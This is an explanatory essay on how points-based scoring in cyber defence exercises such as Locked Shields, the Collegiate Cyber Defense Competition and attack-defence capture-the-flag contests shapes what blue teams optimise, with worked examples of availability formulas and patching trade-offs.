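# How the scoring of red-versus-blue exercises shapes what defenders learn to optimize

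## How red-versus-blue exercises work and what they score

In a red-versus-blue exercise, a red team of specialists attacks a computer network on the organisers' behalf, while a blue team has to defend it and keep it working for its users. The organisers build the network for the exercise, mostly from virtual machines (computers that exist only as software on larger ones), so a successful attack on a simulated power station harms nobody. Armed forces, government agencies, universities and companies take part to train their staff, try out procedures and tools, and see how teams cope under pressure. Organisers often also score the defence in points.

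Security specialists usually divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read secret information. Integrity means that attackers have not altered data or systems. Availability means that a service, such as a mail server or a web shop, answers when someone needs it. Exercises add usability, which means that people can get their work done on the system. These aims can conflict. For example, making a server unreachable protects it from theft but also makes it useless, so organisers have to keep blue teams from doing this.

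### Locked Shields from start to finish

The largest exercise of this kind is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) holds annually in Tallinn, Estonia. It is a "live-fire" exercise, meaning that the red team actually breaks into machines, whereas participants in a tabletop exercise only talk through a crisis. *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (Ottis, 2024) traces its origins to a 2008 exercise between Estonia and Sweden. Four nations took part in the first edition (SecurityWeek, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). In April 2026, 41 nations and more than 4,000 people took part, and 16 blue teams faced about 8,000 attacks in two days (CCDCOE, *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026).

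The red team and the other organisers gather in Tallinn, while the blue teams connect from their own countries. Each blue team combines people from at least two nations (CZ Defence, *NÚKIB, as Part of the Polish-Czech Team, Placed Fourth in Locked Shields*, 2026). One of the 2026 teams played from the Norwegian Cyber Command in Lillehammer (NCIA, *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland*, 2026). *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a master's thesis that draws on interviews and the official report of the 2024 edition, gives the sizes of four blue teams, which range from 118 to 285 members.

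*Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses et al., 2022) describes the event's fictional conflict, in which Berylia, an island country in the northern Atlantic, is in a worsening dispute with its neighbour Crimsonia. The blue teams play rapid-reaction teams helping Berylia, and the red team attacks for Crimsonia. In 2026 the plot included border violations, the construction of artificial islands and a threat to an election. The blue teams defended a network containing power grids, 5G and satellite systems, battle management software and, for the first time, an election system.

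Blue teams begin the event by learning the network, which every team receives in the same condition. They had one day for this in 2022. In 2026, the training and familiarisation phase ran from 13 to 21 April, with play on 22 and 23 April, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Teams use the time to look for weaknesses and prepare scripts that will repair many machines at once. A member of the team that won in 2024 told Tammsoo that the team automated its first thirty minutes of play and did the rest by hand.

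The attacks then come in two phases on each of the two days. The red team follows a campaign plan with timed objectives and may use any type of attack. The blue teams may not attack anyone or disconnect their systems from the network. Ottis, who has helped organise the exercises throughout the series, describes this rule as defending "while providing services". According to Mäses and colleagues, the red team usually attacks confidentiality and integrity first and leaves availability until the very end. If a service goes down before then, its own defenders have usually caused the outage by protecting it too aggressively.

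Mauno Pihelgas, who played on a blue team with his colleague Raido Karro in the final rehearsal of March 2026, says that any system might fall at any moment and that defenders have to decide quickly what matters most and what can wait. The two players say that people who return year after year learn, among other skills, how to avoid "self-inflicted service outages". After play ends, the teams share their experiences in a debriefing, and the organisers send out a fuller report.

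The other teams also have colour names. The white team runs the exercise. It controls the scenario, judges legal and media work, investigates irregularities and enforces the rules. The green team builds and maintains the infrastructure. The yellow team follows the overall situation and evaluates the blue teams' written reports. The white team includes a user simulation team, whose members play the ordinary users of Berylia's systems. When the red team needs a victim to open a malicious file, it asks a simulated user to open it, on the assumption that the user has been tricked. The blue team therefore cannot prevent the click and can only limit the damage.

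### What earns and loses points, and who decides

Every blue team starts with a budget of points. Its score then depends on programs, attackers, simulated users and judges. The table combines the categories that Mäses and colleagues describe with those that Tammsoo takes from the 2024 report.

| Category | What counts | Who or what measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Whether services answer correctly | A program |
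| Usability | Whether people can do their work | The user simulation team |
| Attacks (web, network, client-side) | Theft of data, alteration of systems | The red team |
| Forensics | Correct findings from evidence files | A program, for most tasks |
| Situation reports and threat intelligence reports | Accuracy and quality of the account | The yellow team |
| Legal work | Quality and timeliness of legal analysis | Expert judges |
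| Media work, or strategic communications | Statements, interviews, social media | Expert judges |
| Reverts | Machines that a team resets | The organisers |
| Special points | Unfair losses, breaches of the rules | The white team |

The details change from year to year. For 2025, the organisers redesigned the scoring to reward collaboration and resilience (CCDCOE, *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace*, 2025).

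Exercises measure availability with service checks. At every tick of the game clock, which may be as often as every two minutes, a program contacts each service on a fixed list and tests whether it responds correctly. A service's availability, or uptime, is the share of checks it passes. Defenders lose points for each failed check, and they lose more if the service is important. A common reason for failure is a closed port, which means that the entrance other machines normally use to reach the service is blocked.

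User checks cover systems that are too complicated for a reliable automatic check, and they catch services that respond to the checking program but are of no use to anyone. The user simulation team keeps a list of things a person should be able to do on the systems and works through it regularly, at the same time for all blue teams. If something does not work, the simulated user opens a repair ticket, and the blue team loses more points the longer it stays open. According to Tammsoo, a team can also lose usability points by loading a machine with so many security tools that it slows down.

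For successful attacks the red team keeps the tally. To prove a theft of data, its members produce a flag, a piece of text that the organisers have hidden in the system for this purpose. Damage to integrity is often visible to everyone, as when attackers replace the front page of a website. The attacks fall into three groups. Web attacks exploit flaws in web applications, such as a form that does not filter what a visitor types into it. Network attacks exploit weaknesses in how machines connect, poor firewall rules for example. Client-side attacks go through the human user, with the help of the obliging simulated users described above. (Tammsoo glosses this last group as attacks on computer systems, but the account by Mäses and colleagues, who helped to organise the exercise, points to the client side.)

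For forensics, a sub-team searches the data files it is given for traces of an intruder and enters its findings into a system that marks most answers automatically. The blue team also has to tell commanders and other decision-makers what is going on. It submits one situation report and one threat intelligence report in each phase, and the yellow team compares them with the evidence that the teams have recorded on a shared platform.

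Much of the remaining work consists of injects, which are tasks that the organisers give a blue team during play, such as a legal question about the conflict, a press query or a request from management. In one example from Mäses and colleagues, the team has to provide a screenshot from an industrial control system before planned maintenance, to prove that the system is in a proper state. Legal and media injects have deadlines and no simple answers, and a team may also have to give a live interview. Human judges grade the results. Ottis notes that these grades come with an explanation so that a team can improve during the exercise.

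A revert restores a machine to an earlier saved state. It is a quick way to recover when the team cannot remove an entrenched intruder, but it erases any repairs made since that state was saved, and the organisers deduct points. In 2024 the deduction was small, on average 350 points per team against an average total of about 54,000. That year's winners recovered from the loss of one machine without a revert, by restoring its application on another machine from their own backup and redirecting the traffic there.

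The white team has some discretion over special points. It can use them to compensate a team that lost points through a fault in the organisers' infrastructure, or to punish gaming, which means raising the score without providing the protection or service that the score represents.

### Student competitions and capture-the-flag contests

The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) in the United States uses the same basic arrangement on a much smaller scale. CIAS, a centre at the University of Texas at San Antonio, started it in 2005 with five schools and 40 participants, and it had grown to 241 schools by 2019. Each team of up to eight students takes over a fictional company's existing network rather than designing its own. The students administer the network for at least eight hours a day over several days while professional penetration testers attack it.

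NCCDC's scoring gives prominence to running a business. Under its *Rules and Requirements* (2025), which covers the 2026 season, students gain points by keeping services up and completing injects, which are assigned tasks such as adding a service the company wants. They lose points when they fall short of the promised level of service, use the organisers' recovery services or the red team gets in. Volunteers known as the orange team play customers and employees. Students may also write an incident report describing an attack, what it affected and how they intend to repair the damage. A thorough report can reduce the penalty for that attack. Students see no running total during play, although the organisers may announce rankings at the start of each day.

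In attack-and-defence capture-the-flag contests, every team both attacks and defends, so there is no separate red team. In the usual format, described in ENOWARS's *Playing a CTF*, each team receives the same machine running the same vulnerable services and normally has an hour to study it before the network opens. Once it opens, a program called the gameserver regularly stores new flags in every team's services and later retrieves them, using only the functions available to a legitimate user. If it cannot retrieve a flag, the service counts as faulty. The other teams try to steal the same flags by exploiting the services' flaws. Teams earn points for capturing flags, protecting their own and keeping their services fully operational, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025).

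Because programs do nearly all of the measuring, these contests can be short and very large. CTFtime (2025) lists 140 teams for one nine-hour online contest. But the contests test a narrower idea of defence, which leaves out dealing with lawyers, journalists and frustrated office workers. Organisers do adjust what they reward. Georgia Tech reports that at the 2026 final of DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, teams could for the first time recover part of the points for a stolen flag by finding it in their recorded network traffic. This gave defenders who had failed to stop a theft a reason to work out how it happened.

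All of these formats use points as a proxy for protection, which is much harder to observe, and teams base their actions on the points. What does a blue team learn to do in order to score well, and how much of that would protect a real network?

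## Deciding whether the score is for ranking, training or measurement

Organisers can use a score to rank the blue teams, to train them or to measure how well they defend. They need to decide which purpose matters most before they set the penalty for a failed service check, because a rule that suits one purpose may spoil another. If a team is losing badly on the first afternoon, a trainer would slow the attacks down or explain what is going wrong so that the team could still learn from the second day, but giving that help in a ranked contest would be unfair to the other teams.

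### What a score needs for each purpose

A fair ranking depends on fixed rules and equal conditions, which are hard to arrange when people carry out the attacks, since some red team members are more skilled than others. According to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, Locked Shields holds workshops for the red team beforehand to even out these differences. Realism can also make scoring less fair. Suppose two blue teams have equally good press officers, and journalists call only after a successful attack, as they would in real life. The team with the stronger technical defence would get fewer calls, and so fewer chances to earn points for answering them.

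In training, a team needs to learn quickly what it did wrong and why, and this is rarely clear from points alone. Locked Shields judges used to award points directly, so a team might receive 1,600 for one task and 350 for another. The 350 could be the better performance if the maximum was 360 for that task and 3,200 for the other. The organisers now record a grade first, then convert it into points according to the importance of the task.

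A score used for measurement must be valid, meaning that it reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Suppose a team hands in an excellent report ten minutes late and receives zero. In a competition this is defensible, since everyone knew the deadline. But the zero is wrong as a measurement of the team's ability to analyse an attack, because the team may have understood the attack perfectly and managed its time badly.

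Bianchi, Bassetti and Spognardi (2023), in *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges*, object that automatic scoring usually ignores how a team defended itself. They propose comparing the red team's reports with the blue team's to calculate four scores, which cover whether the defenders recognised the attackers' techniques, whether they knew the right response, whether they carried it out, and how soon they noticed the attack. The separate scores would be more useful to a trainer than a total. However, the paper includes no trial on real teams, and the proposed method averages the scores into one final number, which would hide the differences between them.

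### How rewards divide a team's effort

Economists have studied a similar problem in setting wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking in order to teach the basic skills in the test.

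In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. Write t for the list of efforts, C(t) for what they cost the worker and B(t) for what they are worth to the employer. The employer sees only imperfect measurements, x = μ(t) + e, where μ(t) is what the measurements would be without error and e is random error. Pay is a fixed wage β plus a bonus rate α for each measurement:

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

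The worker chooses the efforts that maximise the expected bonus minus C(t). The employer knows this and sets the bonus rates to maximise B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα. The last term is the extra pay needed to compensate the worker for pay that depends partly on luck. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r), the size of the measurement errors (Σ) and the bonus rates (α).

Holmstrom and Milgrom then mostly assume that the worker's cost depends only on total effort across tasks. A higher bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others. So the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for the tasks that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure some of the output well.

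Points are not wages, but a blue team that cares about its place in the ranking faces the same choice. Suppose it has ten hours of skilled work to divide between keeping services up (a hours) and investigating intrusions (b hours), and its score is

8√a + 2√b.

Because of the square roots, each further hour on a task adds fewer points than the hour before. The team scores highest when a little more time would add the same number of points on either task. Extra time adds points at a rate of 4/√a per hour on uptime and 1/√b per hour on investigation. These rates are equal when a = 16b, which gives about 9.4 hours for uptime and 0.6 hours, or 35 minutes, for investigation. Uptime therefore gets sixteen times as much of the team's time as investigation, although its coefficient is only four times as large. If both coefficients were 5, the team would spend five hours on each task.

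Suppose the organisers care about both tasks equally, so the defence is worth 5√a + 5√b to them. A team that divides its time evenly produces a defence worth 22.4, while the team that maximises its official score produces one worth 19.2, about 14% less. The second team still wins under the official formula, by 26.1 points to 22.4.

The obvious remedy is to raise the reward for investigation, which works if judges can recognise a good one. If they can't, they may reward luck or report length, and lowering the reward for uptime may be better. That only works if defenders will investigate a fair amount without being rewarded for it, which seems plausible for specialists who volunteered for an exercise but less so for a team under orders to win.

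Organisers can also draw two remedies from the model without changing the points. An employer can forbid an activity instead of paying people to do something else, as organisers do when they forbid blue teams to disconnect from the network. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that nobody is tempted to neglect one for the other. Blue teams already have separate sub-teams for forensics, reporting and so on, but their leaders can move people between them. One of the teams that Tammsoo studied did this on the second day in 2024, when its leader noticed that forensics was understaffed. As long as leaders can do this, they will still be tempted to move people from unmeasurable tasks to measurable ones.

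*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 essay, collects examples of rewards that produced the wrong behaviour. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers usually complained only when they were paid too little, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blames such results partly on managers' fondness for simple numbers and their habit of rewarding whatever is easiest to see.

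Locked Shields has had a similar problem. In the master's thesis *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*, Maennel (2017) analysed what teams wrote about their learning at that year's event. Because teams lost points for reverting a system, some participants kept struggling to restore a service when they could have accepted their mistake and learned from it.

People often explain such cases by Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, the number of incident reports that a team files may be a fair sign of its alertness when reports earn no points. If every report earns points, teams will report trivial events, and the number will no longer be a good sign of alertness. The problem in the worked example is different, because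 the uptime figure remains accurate and the harm falls on investigation.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, dispute Kerr's view that inconsistent rewards are a folly, arguing that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. Locked Shields is arguably in this position, since it names a winner and is also meant to help everyone learn.

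### What teams want from the score

After the 2022 event, the organisers received 238 survey responses from blue team members, a response rate of about 10%. When asked an open question about what had not met their expectations, 13% of them (about 31 people) brought up the scoring. The most common complaint, from over 40% (roughly 12 people), was that the scoring was unclear or not transparent. Over 25% (roughly eight people) wanted more feedback and better reasons for their marks. Mäses and colleagues give these percentages as shares of "respondents", but they can only be shares of the 31. One participant wrote that the event should be "a training exercise, not a game to be scored".

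This is thin evidence of discontent, especially as 93% of all respondents would recommend Locked Shields to colleagues. It is more useful for showing that the dissatisfied respondents wanted to know what they had done right and wrong, and to know it sooner. Publishing the formula would only partly help them, because a team can know how many points a legal answer is worth without knowing why its own answer was poor. The organisers also want to keep some details back to prevent tricks.

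In 2016 the organisers of Locked Shields asked teams whether they saw the exercise as a competition or a learning event, and 15 of the 17 teams that answered chose learning. Some added that their technical staff saw it this way, while managers saw a competition. In 2021 the organisers also put learning first, concentrating on individual feedback and not sharing the general ranking. Most of the blue teams then posted their total scores in the general chat, which let anyone put the ranking together. This is probably better evidence of what teams wanted than their survey answers, and it suggests that they cared about their rank. They may still have wanted to learn, because a total of 54,000 points means little to a team that doesn't know what the others got.

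Tammsoo's interviews with members of four teams from 2024, which the thesis identifies by letter, show how much aims can differ within one event. Team F mainly wanted its experienced members to teach the newer ones, with winning as a secondary goal. Team H wanted to let as many people as possible from different agencies experience the event, and 60–70% of its members were new. Teams J and P wanted to win, and Team P did.

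These aims affected how the teams prepared. Reusing last year's solution makes sense for a team that wants to win, but not for a team that wants its new members to learn how to build one. Team F avoided reusing whole solutions from earlier years, to keep to "the spirit of the exercise". Team J reused automation scripts from earlier years, met weekly in sub-teams and held several full rehearsals, where it found that some of the old scripts no longer worked. Team P ran two large internal exercises of its own.

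J and P finished well ahead of F and H, whose totals were close to the average. The teams' aims may not be the only reason, because J had more than twice as many members as F, and both F and H admitted their preparation had only been "okay". Tammsoo conducted seven interviews about nine months after the event, including only one each with F and H. All four teams felt they had achieved their goals, including J, which had wanted to come first and did not. Nobody tested whether the members of F and H learned more than the others, so the interviews don't show whether a high score comes at the expense of learning.

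### The case for competition and the doubts about it

The main argument for competition is that it motivates participants. One Locked Shields organiser told Maennel, "if you don't score–they will not do it". Of the 117 participants who answered Maennel's questionnaire before the 2017 event, 53% had spent between 10 and 50 hours preparing, and another 22% had spent more than 50. Much of the learning probably happens during this preparation, when people have time to read, try things and ask colleagues.

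Every team was preparing for a scored event, so we can't tell how much they would have prepared for an unscored one. Research on educational games gives some reason for caution. Maennel cites a meta-analysis by Wouters and colleagues, which found that such games led to better learning and retention but were not more motivating. She also notes that few studies have examined whether a game needs competition to teach well, and that being on the losing team may spoil the experience.

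In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, and Brita Achberger write of the winner's crown that "victory in cyberspace will never be this clear." They point out that exercises rarely last more than a few days, whereas real operations can go on for years. An intruder may install a backdoor, a hidden way back into the system, and not use it until many months later. A blue team could therefore win an exercise with an undiscovered backdoor still in its network.

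Smeets and Achberger also report that early editions of Locked Shields gave extra points for cooperation with other blue teams, but the organisers found cooperation hard to measure meaningfully and hard to reconcile with a contest. If, for example, sharing a warning earns a team 100 points and saves its rival 300, the team falls 200 points further behind that rival. A team that wants to learn, or to beat its own score from last year, still has good reason to share the warning, but a team that wants to win may keep it to itself. The 2025 redesign of the scoring has the same problem. As long as the organisers publish a ranking, they will have to make any bonus for collaboration large enough to outweigh the help that sharing gives a rival.

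### What studies of learning have found

A team of beginners can finish last and still learn more than the experts who win, so Maennel looked for a way to measure learning separately from points. Her method records when each attack starts and succeeds, and when the defenders notice it, begin to respond and finish dealing with it. If the gaps between these times get shorter during the exercise, the team has presumably learned something.

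She tried this in 2017, when a red team attacked the control system of an airport fuelling station to try to spill the fuel. One blue team took 3 minutes 39 seconds to stop the first spill and 6 minutes 44 seconds to stop the second. By the end of the next day it took seven seconds, although the attackers had used at least two different methods. This is the most direct sign of learning in any of these studies, but it comes from one team at one fuelling station, and the team may have learned little more than how to turn off that pump.

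The trial also showed how unreliable a team's own records can be. The same team reported first noticing something suspicious at 09:00, but the scoring system showed that the first spill had stopped at 07:44. Somebody had evidently dealt with it without telling the person who wrote the reports. This exposes a weakness in the proposal by Bianchi and colleagues, which calculates a team's response time from the two sides' reports. The attack began at 07:35, so their formula would give this team a response time of 85 minutes, although it stopped the fuel within ten.

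Feedback is easier to study than learning, because researchers can ask about it immediately. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes an experiment at Masaryk University in Brno, where 20 professionals in five teams defended the network of a railway administration for six hours. About half an hour after the end, each team could explore a timeline of its own score, with a dot and a short explanation for every penalty or award that the organisers had entered by hand. At Locked Shields, by comparison, teams waited about a month after the debriefing for a detailed workshop.

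Thirteen of the participants rated the timeline's usefulness, giving it an average of 3.53 out of 5. The highest-scoring team gave it the lowest rating, though its members spent the longest time looking at it. Three teams asked for more detail about how the attacks had happened. The timeline also suggested that teams had often been slow to answer requests from users and journalists. The researchers could not tell whether the teams had considered these requests unimportant or had been too busy with the attacks, and a trainer would need to know which before giving advice.

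None of this shows what people still do differently a year later. Maennel surveyed the teams from 2016 to find out, but only 4 of 19 replied. All four agreed that they had learned something that changed or helped their work. Three estimated that their performance at work had improved by 1–20%, and the fourth chose 51–80%, an estimate that is hard to trust. Of the returning participants who answered the 2017 questionnaire, 69% recalled a skill from an earlier Locked Shields, but they wrote little about what it was. Most teams had also replaced more than half of their members since the year before, so they may have lost what those members had learned together.

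Later work has not filled the gap. Tammsoo mentions an analysis of regional CCDC contests in 2020, in which more experienced teams, and teams with earlier simulation training, kept more services running and handled attacks and injects better. Practice could explain this, but so could better students being more likely to return. The analysis also measured success by the contest's own points, so it cannot distinguish improvement at protecting a network from improvement at the contest. A CCDCOE survey in 2025 asked blue teams about their defensive methods and again received very few replies.

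## Scoring availability

Organisers can measure availability more thoroughly than any other part of defence, because a program can test every service each minute without anyone having to judge the result. They must still decide how many points a team should lose for each minute of downtime. That penalty affects whether a blue team closes a security hole at once, waits for a better moment or leaves it open.

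### The 2018 system at Locked Shields

*Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes how Locked Shields measured and scored availability in 2018. Each of the 22 blue teams was responsible for 140 machines, which provided 1,425 services. The system tested every service at least once a minute, which came to about 34 million checks in 16 hours of play. It ran some checks from inside a team's network, some from outside and some from both, depending on who needed the service.

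To check a web page, for example, a script connected to the team's server, downloaded the page and looked for the correct content. The scoring server started every check itself. Ordinary monitoring systems often let machines test themselves and report the results, but a competing team would have had a reason to forge them.

A team could earn up to 20,000 points for availability, about a third of all the points it could gain. The organisers gave each service a weight, W, according to its importance. If U is the service's uptime, written as a number between 0 and 1, the service earned

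points = W × W^(U − 1) = W^U.

A service with a weight of 1,000 earned 1,000 points for perfect uptime but only about 501 for 90% uptime. The penalty was milder for less important services. At 90% uptime, a service with a weight of 100 earned 63% of its maximum points, and one with a weight of 10 earned 79%.

Pihelgas justifies this harsh penalty by citing professional standards. IT departments commonly expect the systems their customers rely on to be up 99.9% of the time, which allows about ten minutes of downtime a week. A service with 90% uptime in the exercise is down for more than an hour and a half over two days.

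The comparison is slightly unfair to the defenders, though. Over four weeks, the same standard allows about 40 minutes of downtime, enough for half an hour of planned maintenance, but half an hour is 3% of a 16-hour game. On the other hand, the exercise fits thousands of attacks into those 16 hours, so a vulnerability that might go unnoticed for months in a real company is much more dangerous in the game.

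### When it pays to patch

Closing a security hole often means taking the service offline to install a patch. If a team does this for half an hour with a service that has a weight of 1,000 and otherwise perfect uptime, the service's uptime falls to 96.9% and its score to 806, a loss of 194 points. Under a linear rule, where points fall in proportion to uptime, the team would lose only 31.

Suppose that an intrusion through the hole would lose the team 500 points (an invented figure) and that the patch would certainly prevent it. If the chance of the intrusion is p, leaving the hole open loses 500p points on average. Patching therefore improves the expected score only if p is above 39% under the 2018 rule, compared with 6% under the linear rule. If the chance is 20%, a team that cares only about points will patch the hole under the linear rule and leave it open under the 2018 rule.

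Few services carried so much weight. If the weights added up to the 20,000 available points, the average service had a weight of about 14, and half an hour offline would have lost the team roughly one point. A team could patch such a service at almost any level of risk. The formula encouraged defenders to patch minor services freely and to hesitate over the most important ones, presumably the ones attackers most want to break into.

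The calculation also holds only if one patch is enough to prevent an intrusion. A member of team F, which played in 2024, told Tammsoo that fixing 19 out of 20 serious holes is no better than fixing none if the red team knows about all 20. In that case a single patch hardly reduces the chance of an intrusion, so it would not be worth giving up even 31 points.

Instead, Team F put its web applications in sandboxes, closed environments that keep an intruder away from the rest of the machine. The attackers could not bring down any of its web servers, and its availability score was well above average. But the team had put less work into repairing the applications, so the attackers could still deface the sites and steal data. This was a sensible choice for availability points alone, since a website can pass its checks while leaking data.

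Teams lose no points for patching if they finish before scoring starts. Pihelgas mentions that Locked Shields did not score the first 30 minutes of play, so that teams could patch and secure their machines, and that the red team could not attack during this time. Repairs that would have lost a team 194 points later in the morning lost it none if finished in that half hour. This gives teams a strong reason to prepare scripts in advance, and it probably explains why teams J and P both wrote detailed plans for their first 30 minutes in 2024.

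### Services that are no longer worth saving

Under the 2018 formula, each hour offline removed the same share of the points a service had left. With a weight of 1,000, that share was about 35%, so a service lost 351 points in the first hour, 228 in the second and 148 in the third. A team therefore had a lot to lose from a short outage of a healthy service, but little to gain from repairing one that had been down for a long time.

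Suppose a service is down for the whole first day. If the team repairs it overnight and keeps it running throughout the second day, its uptime is 50% and it earns 32 points. If the team abandons it, it still earns one point, because any weight to the power of zero is one. A full day of restored service is therefore worth 31 points, while a linear rule would give 500. Real users would need the service as much on the second day as on the first.

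The formula also gave teams a reason to sacrifice one service for another. Suppose a team runs two services, each with a weight of 1,000, and cannot avoid 3.2 hours of downtime between them. If it splits the downtime equally, both services have 90% uptime and together earn 1,002 points. If one service takes all the downtime, that service earns 251 points and the other earns 1,000, for a total of 1,251. The team gains 249 points by choosing the second option, even if the users of both services would be much better off with two short outages than with one long one.

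These sums show what a team would do if it knew the formula and cared only about points. Actual teams did not necessarily behave this way. Pihelgas reports that some teams put excellent uptime ahead of security, while others locked their systems down so completely that they probably blocked the scoring checks as well. He planned to use data from past exercises to find out which strategies worked best.

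### The S-shaped curve

In 2021 Locked Shields switched to Richards' curve, a flexible version of the S-shaped logistic curve. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* explains that the curve reflects users' patience. At first people hardly mind if a service is down. Then they lose patience, and their frustration grows quickly. Eventually they no longer care whether the service works 5% or 10% of the time, because they cannot use it either way.

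A simple example with invented settings shows how this changes the incentives. Let a service earn

points = 1,007 / (1 + e^(−20(U − 0.75))),

where e is about 2.718. The curve is steepest at an uptime of 75%, the number 20 determines how steep it is, and the 1,007 makes perfect uptime worth 1,000 points.

| Uptime in a 16-hour game | Linear rule | 2018 formula, W = 1,000 | S-shaped example |
|---|---|---|---|
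| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 96.9% (half an hour offline) | 969 | 806 | 994 |
| 90% | 900 | 501 | 959 |
| 75% | 750 | 178 | 503 |
| 50% | 500 | 32 | 7 |

With these settings, a team loses only six points for the first half hour offline, so a patch that takes that long and prevents a 500-point intrusion is worth applying if the chance of the intrusion is just over 1%. But if the service has already fallen to 75%, the team loses about 150 points for another half hour. It can do some planned maintenance early on but has to be careful later. It still has almost no reason to restore a service that has been down for most of the game, since the curve is also flat at low availability.

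The result depends on where the organisers place the steep part of the curve. At 97%, half an hour of patching would again lose a team many points. Organisers therefore need to know roughly when users run out of patience, and Mäses and colleagues admit that more research is needed on whether the curve matches how real users feel. The answer probably varies between services, since an hour without a staff newsletter is less serious than an hour without the controls of a power station.

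The argument from patience has another problem. People lose patience during a single long outage, but uptime is totaled over the whole game. Thirty one-minute outages and one thirty-minute outage therefore give the same uptime and the same score, although users may react to them quite differently.

### Linear rules and penalties for repeated failures

The north-eastern regional contest of the CCDC, the American student competition, uses a linear rule. According to NECCDL, the league that runs it, each successful check adds points, with more for important services, and a failed check neither adds nor removes points. These checks make up half of the positive score. A team misses out on the same number of points for each minute a service is down, whether the service had run without fault until then or had been down all day, so the team always has the same reason to repair it.

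The weakness of a linear rule is that teams lose few points for downtime. In the earlier example, a team would take an important service offline for half an hour to avoid only a 7% chance of a 500-point intrusion, and it might do the same with many other services. NECCDL deals with this by treating any disconnection of a service as unauthorised. Depending on how serious the disconnection is, the team may be charged with violating its service-level agreement (SLA), a promise to customers about a service's reliability.

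Organisers can also build such penalties into the scoring program. Scoring Engine's *SLA Penalties & Dynamic Scoring*, the documentation for an open-source program that runs contests of this type, describes an optional penalty for consecutive failures. The standard version deducts 10% of the points a service has earned once it fails five checks in a row, and another 10% for each further failure, up to 50%. Organisers can instead have the penalty double with each failure, from 10% to 20% and then 40%.

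Suppose a game has 100 checks worth ten points each, and a service fails nine of them. If the failures are scattered, the service earns 910 points. If it fails the last nine checks in a row, it reaches the maximum penalty and keeps only 455. Penalizing consecutive failures reflects users losing patience better than a curve based on total uptime does. A team that makes a short repair loses only the points for the missed checks, so it has an urgent reason to restore a service before the fifth consecutive failure.

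However, the count resets whenever a check succeeds. A team with a long repair could therefore avoid the penalty by bringing the service back for one check and then taking it down again. Users might well prefer one planned outage to a service that keeps going down while they are working. The documentation advises organisers to choose a threshold that gives teams a reasonable time to recover. The time a threshold allows depends on how often the checks run. Five failures take five minutes if there is a check every minute and 25 minutes if there is one every five.

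Scoring Engine also lets organisers change how many points uptime is worth during the game. One of its examples doubles the points for the first 20 rounds of checks to encourage teams to set up their services quickly. A team would then lose twice as many points for downtime when it most needs to patch a network it has just taken over. The unscored half hour at Locked Shields has the opposite effect, since it lets teams secure their systems before uptime counts.

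### Why people check the services too

ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, written for the contests at Iowa State University, gives one example of a fault that user checks can find, a website that lets a user upload a file but not open it afterward. Teams also lose usability points if a user's data disappears because the defenders restored an old copy of a machine without backing up the data. A program that only checks whether the website responds would miss both faults.

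Better scripts can catch some faults. Locked Shields has used scripts that log in to a web shop, buy something and confirm that the order was saved. But Pihelgas warns that such scripts are hard to debug, and that a broken one may report a working site as faulty. People can cope with a moved button or a slightly different page, but they are much slower than programs. The volunteers at Iowa State make between two and four full usability checks in a contest, so a team may lose no points for a fault it repairs between checks.

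User checks and automated checks can also depend on each other. Under ISEAGE's *Competition Rules*, a server earns no points from the automated scanner unless it meets the requirements for access and functions. A team therefore cannot make up for an unusable server by keeping it online all day.

In the north-eastern contest, organisers check at random whether one employee can connect to one system. According to NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), each failure loses the team five points from a budget of 1,000 that it can also use for technical help. The team can regain the points if its incident report explains the cause, the red team confirms the attack, and the response was appropriate. Defenders can therefore regain points lost by cutting off an employee's access to contain a real intruder, but not points lost by locking employees out by mistake.

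Such mistakes are common enough that NECCDL has a set penalty for undoing them. If a team's own firewall rules cut off a machine, the technicians will remove the rules for 30 points, the same penalty as for resetting a server. The penalties for successive penalized requests are multiplied by the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13), so seven requests with a base penalty of 30 would use up 990 of the 1,000 points. A careful team will test its firewall rules on one machine before applying them to all the others.

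Even experienced defenders make these mistakes. At Locked Shields in 2024, team H used Windows group policies, which apply the same settings to many machines at once, to secure its network. On some machines these policies blocked remote desktop, which lets people use a computer from somewhere else. Some of the team's security tools also slowed its systems. Team P installed a filter in front of its web applications to stop attacks, but the filter also blocked legitimate connections, and the team lost usability points.

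The red team can also cause a loss of usability. Team J lost points because the red team deleted an important system file from a Windows machine. A simulated user who cannot work may not know whether an attacker or a defender is to blame, and the usability score does not distinguish between them.

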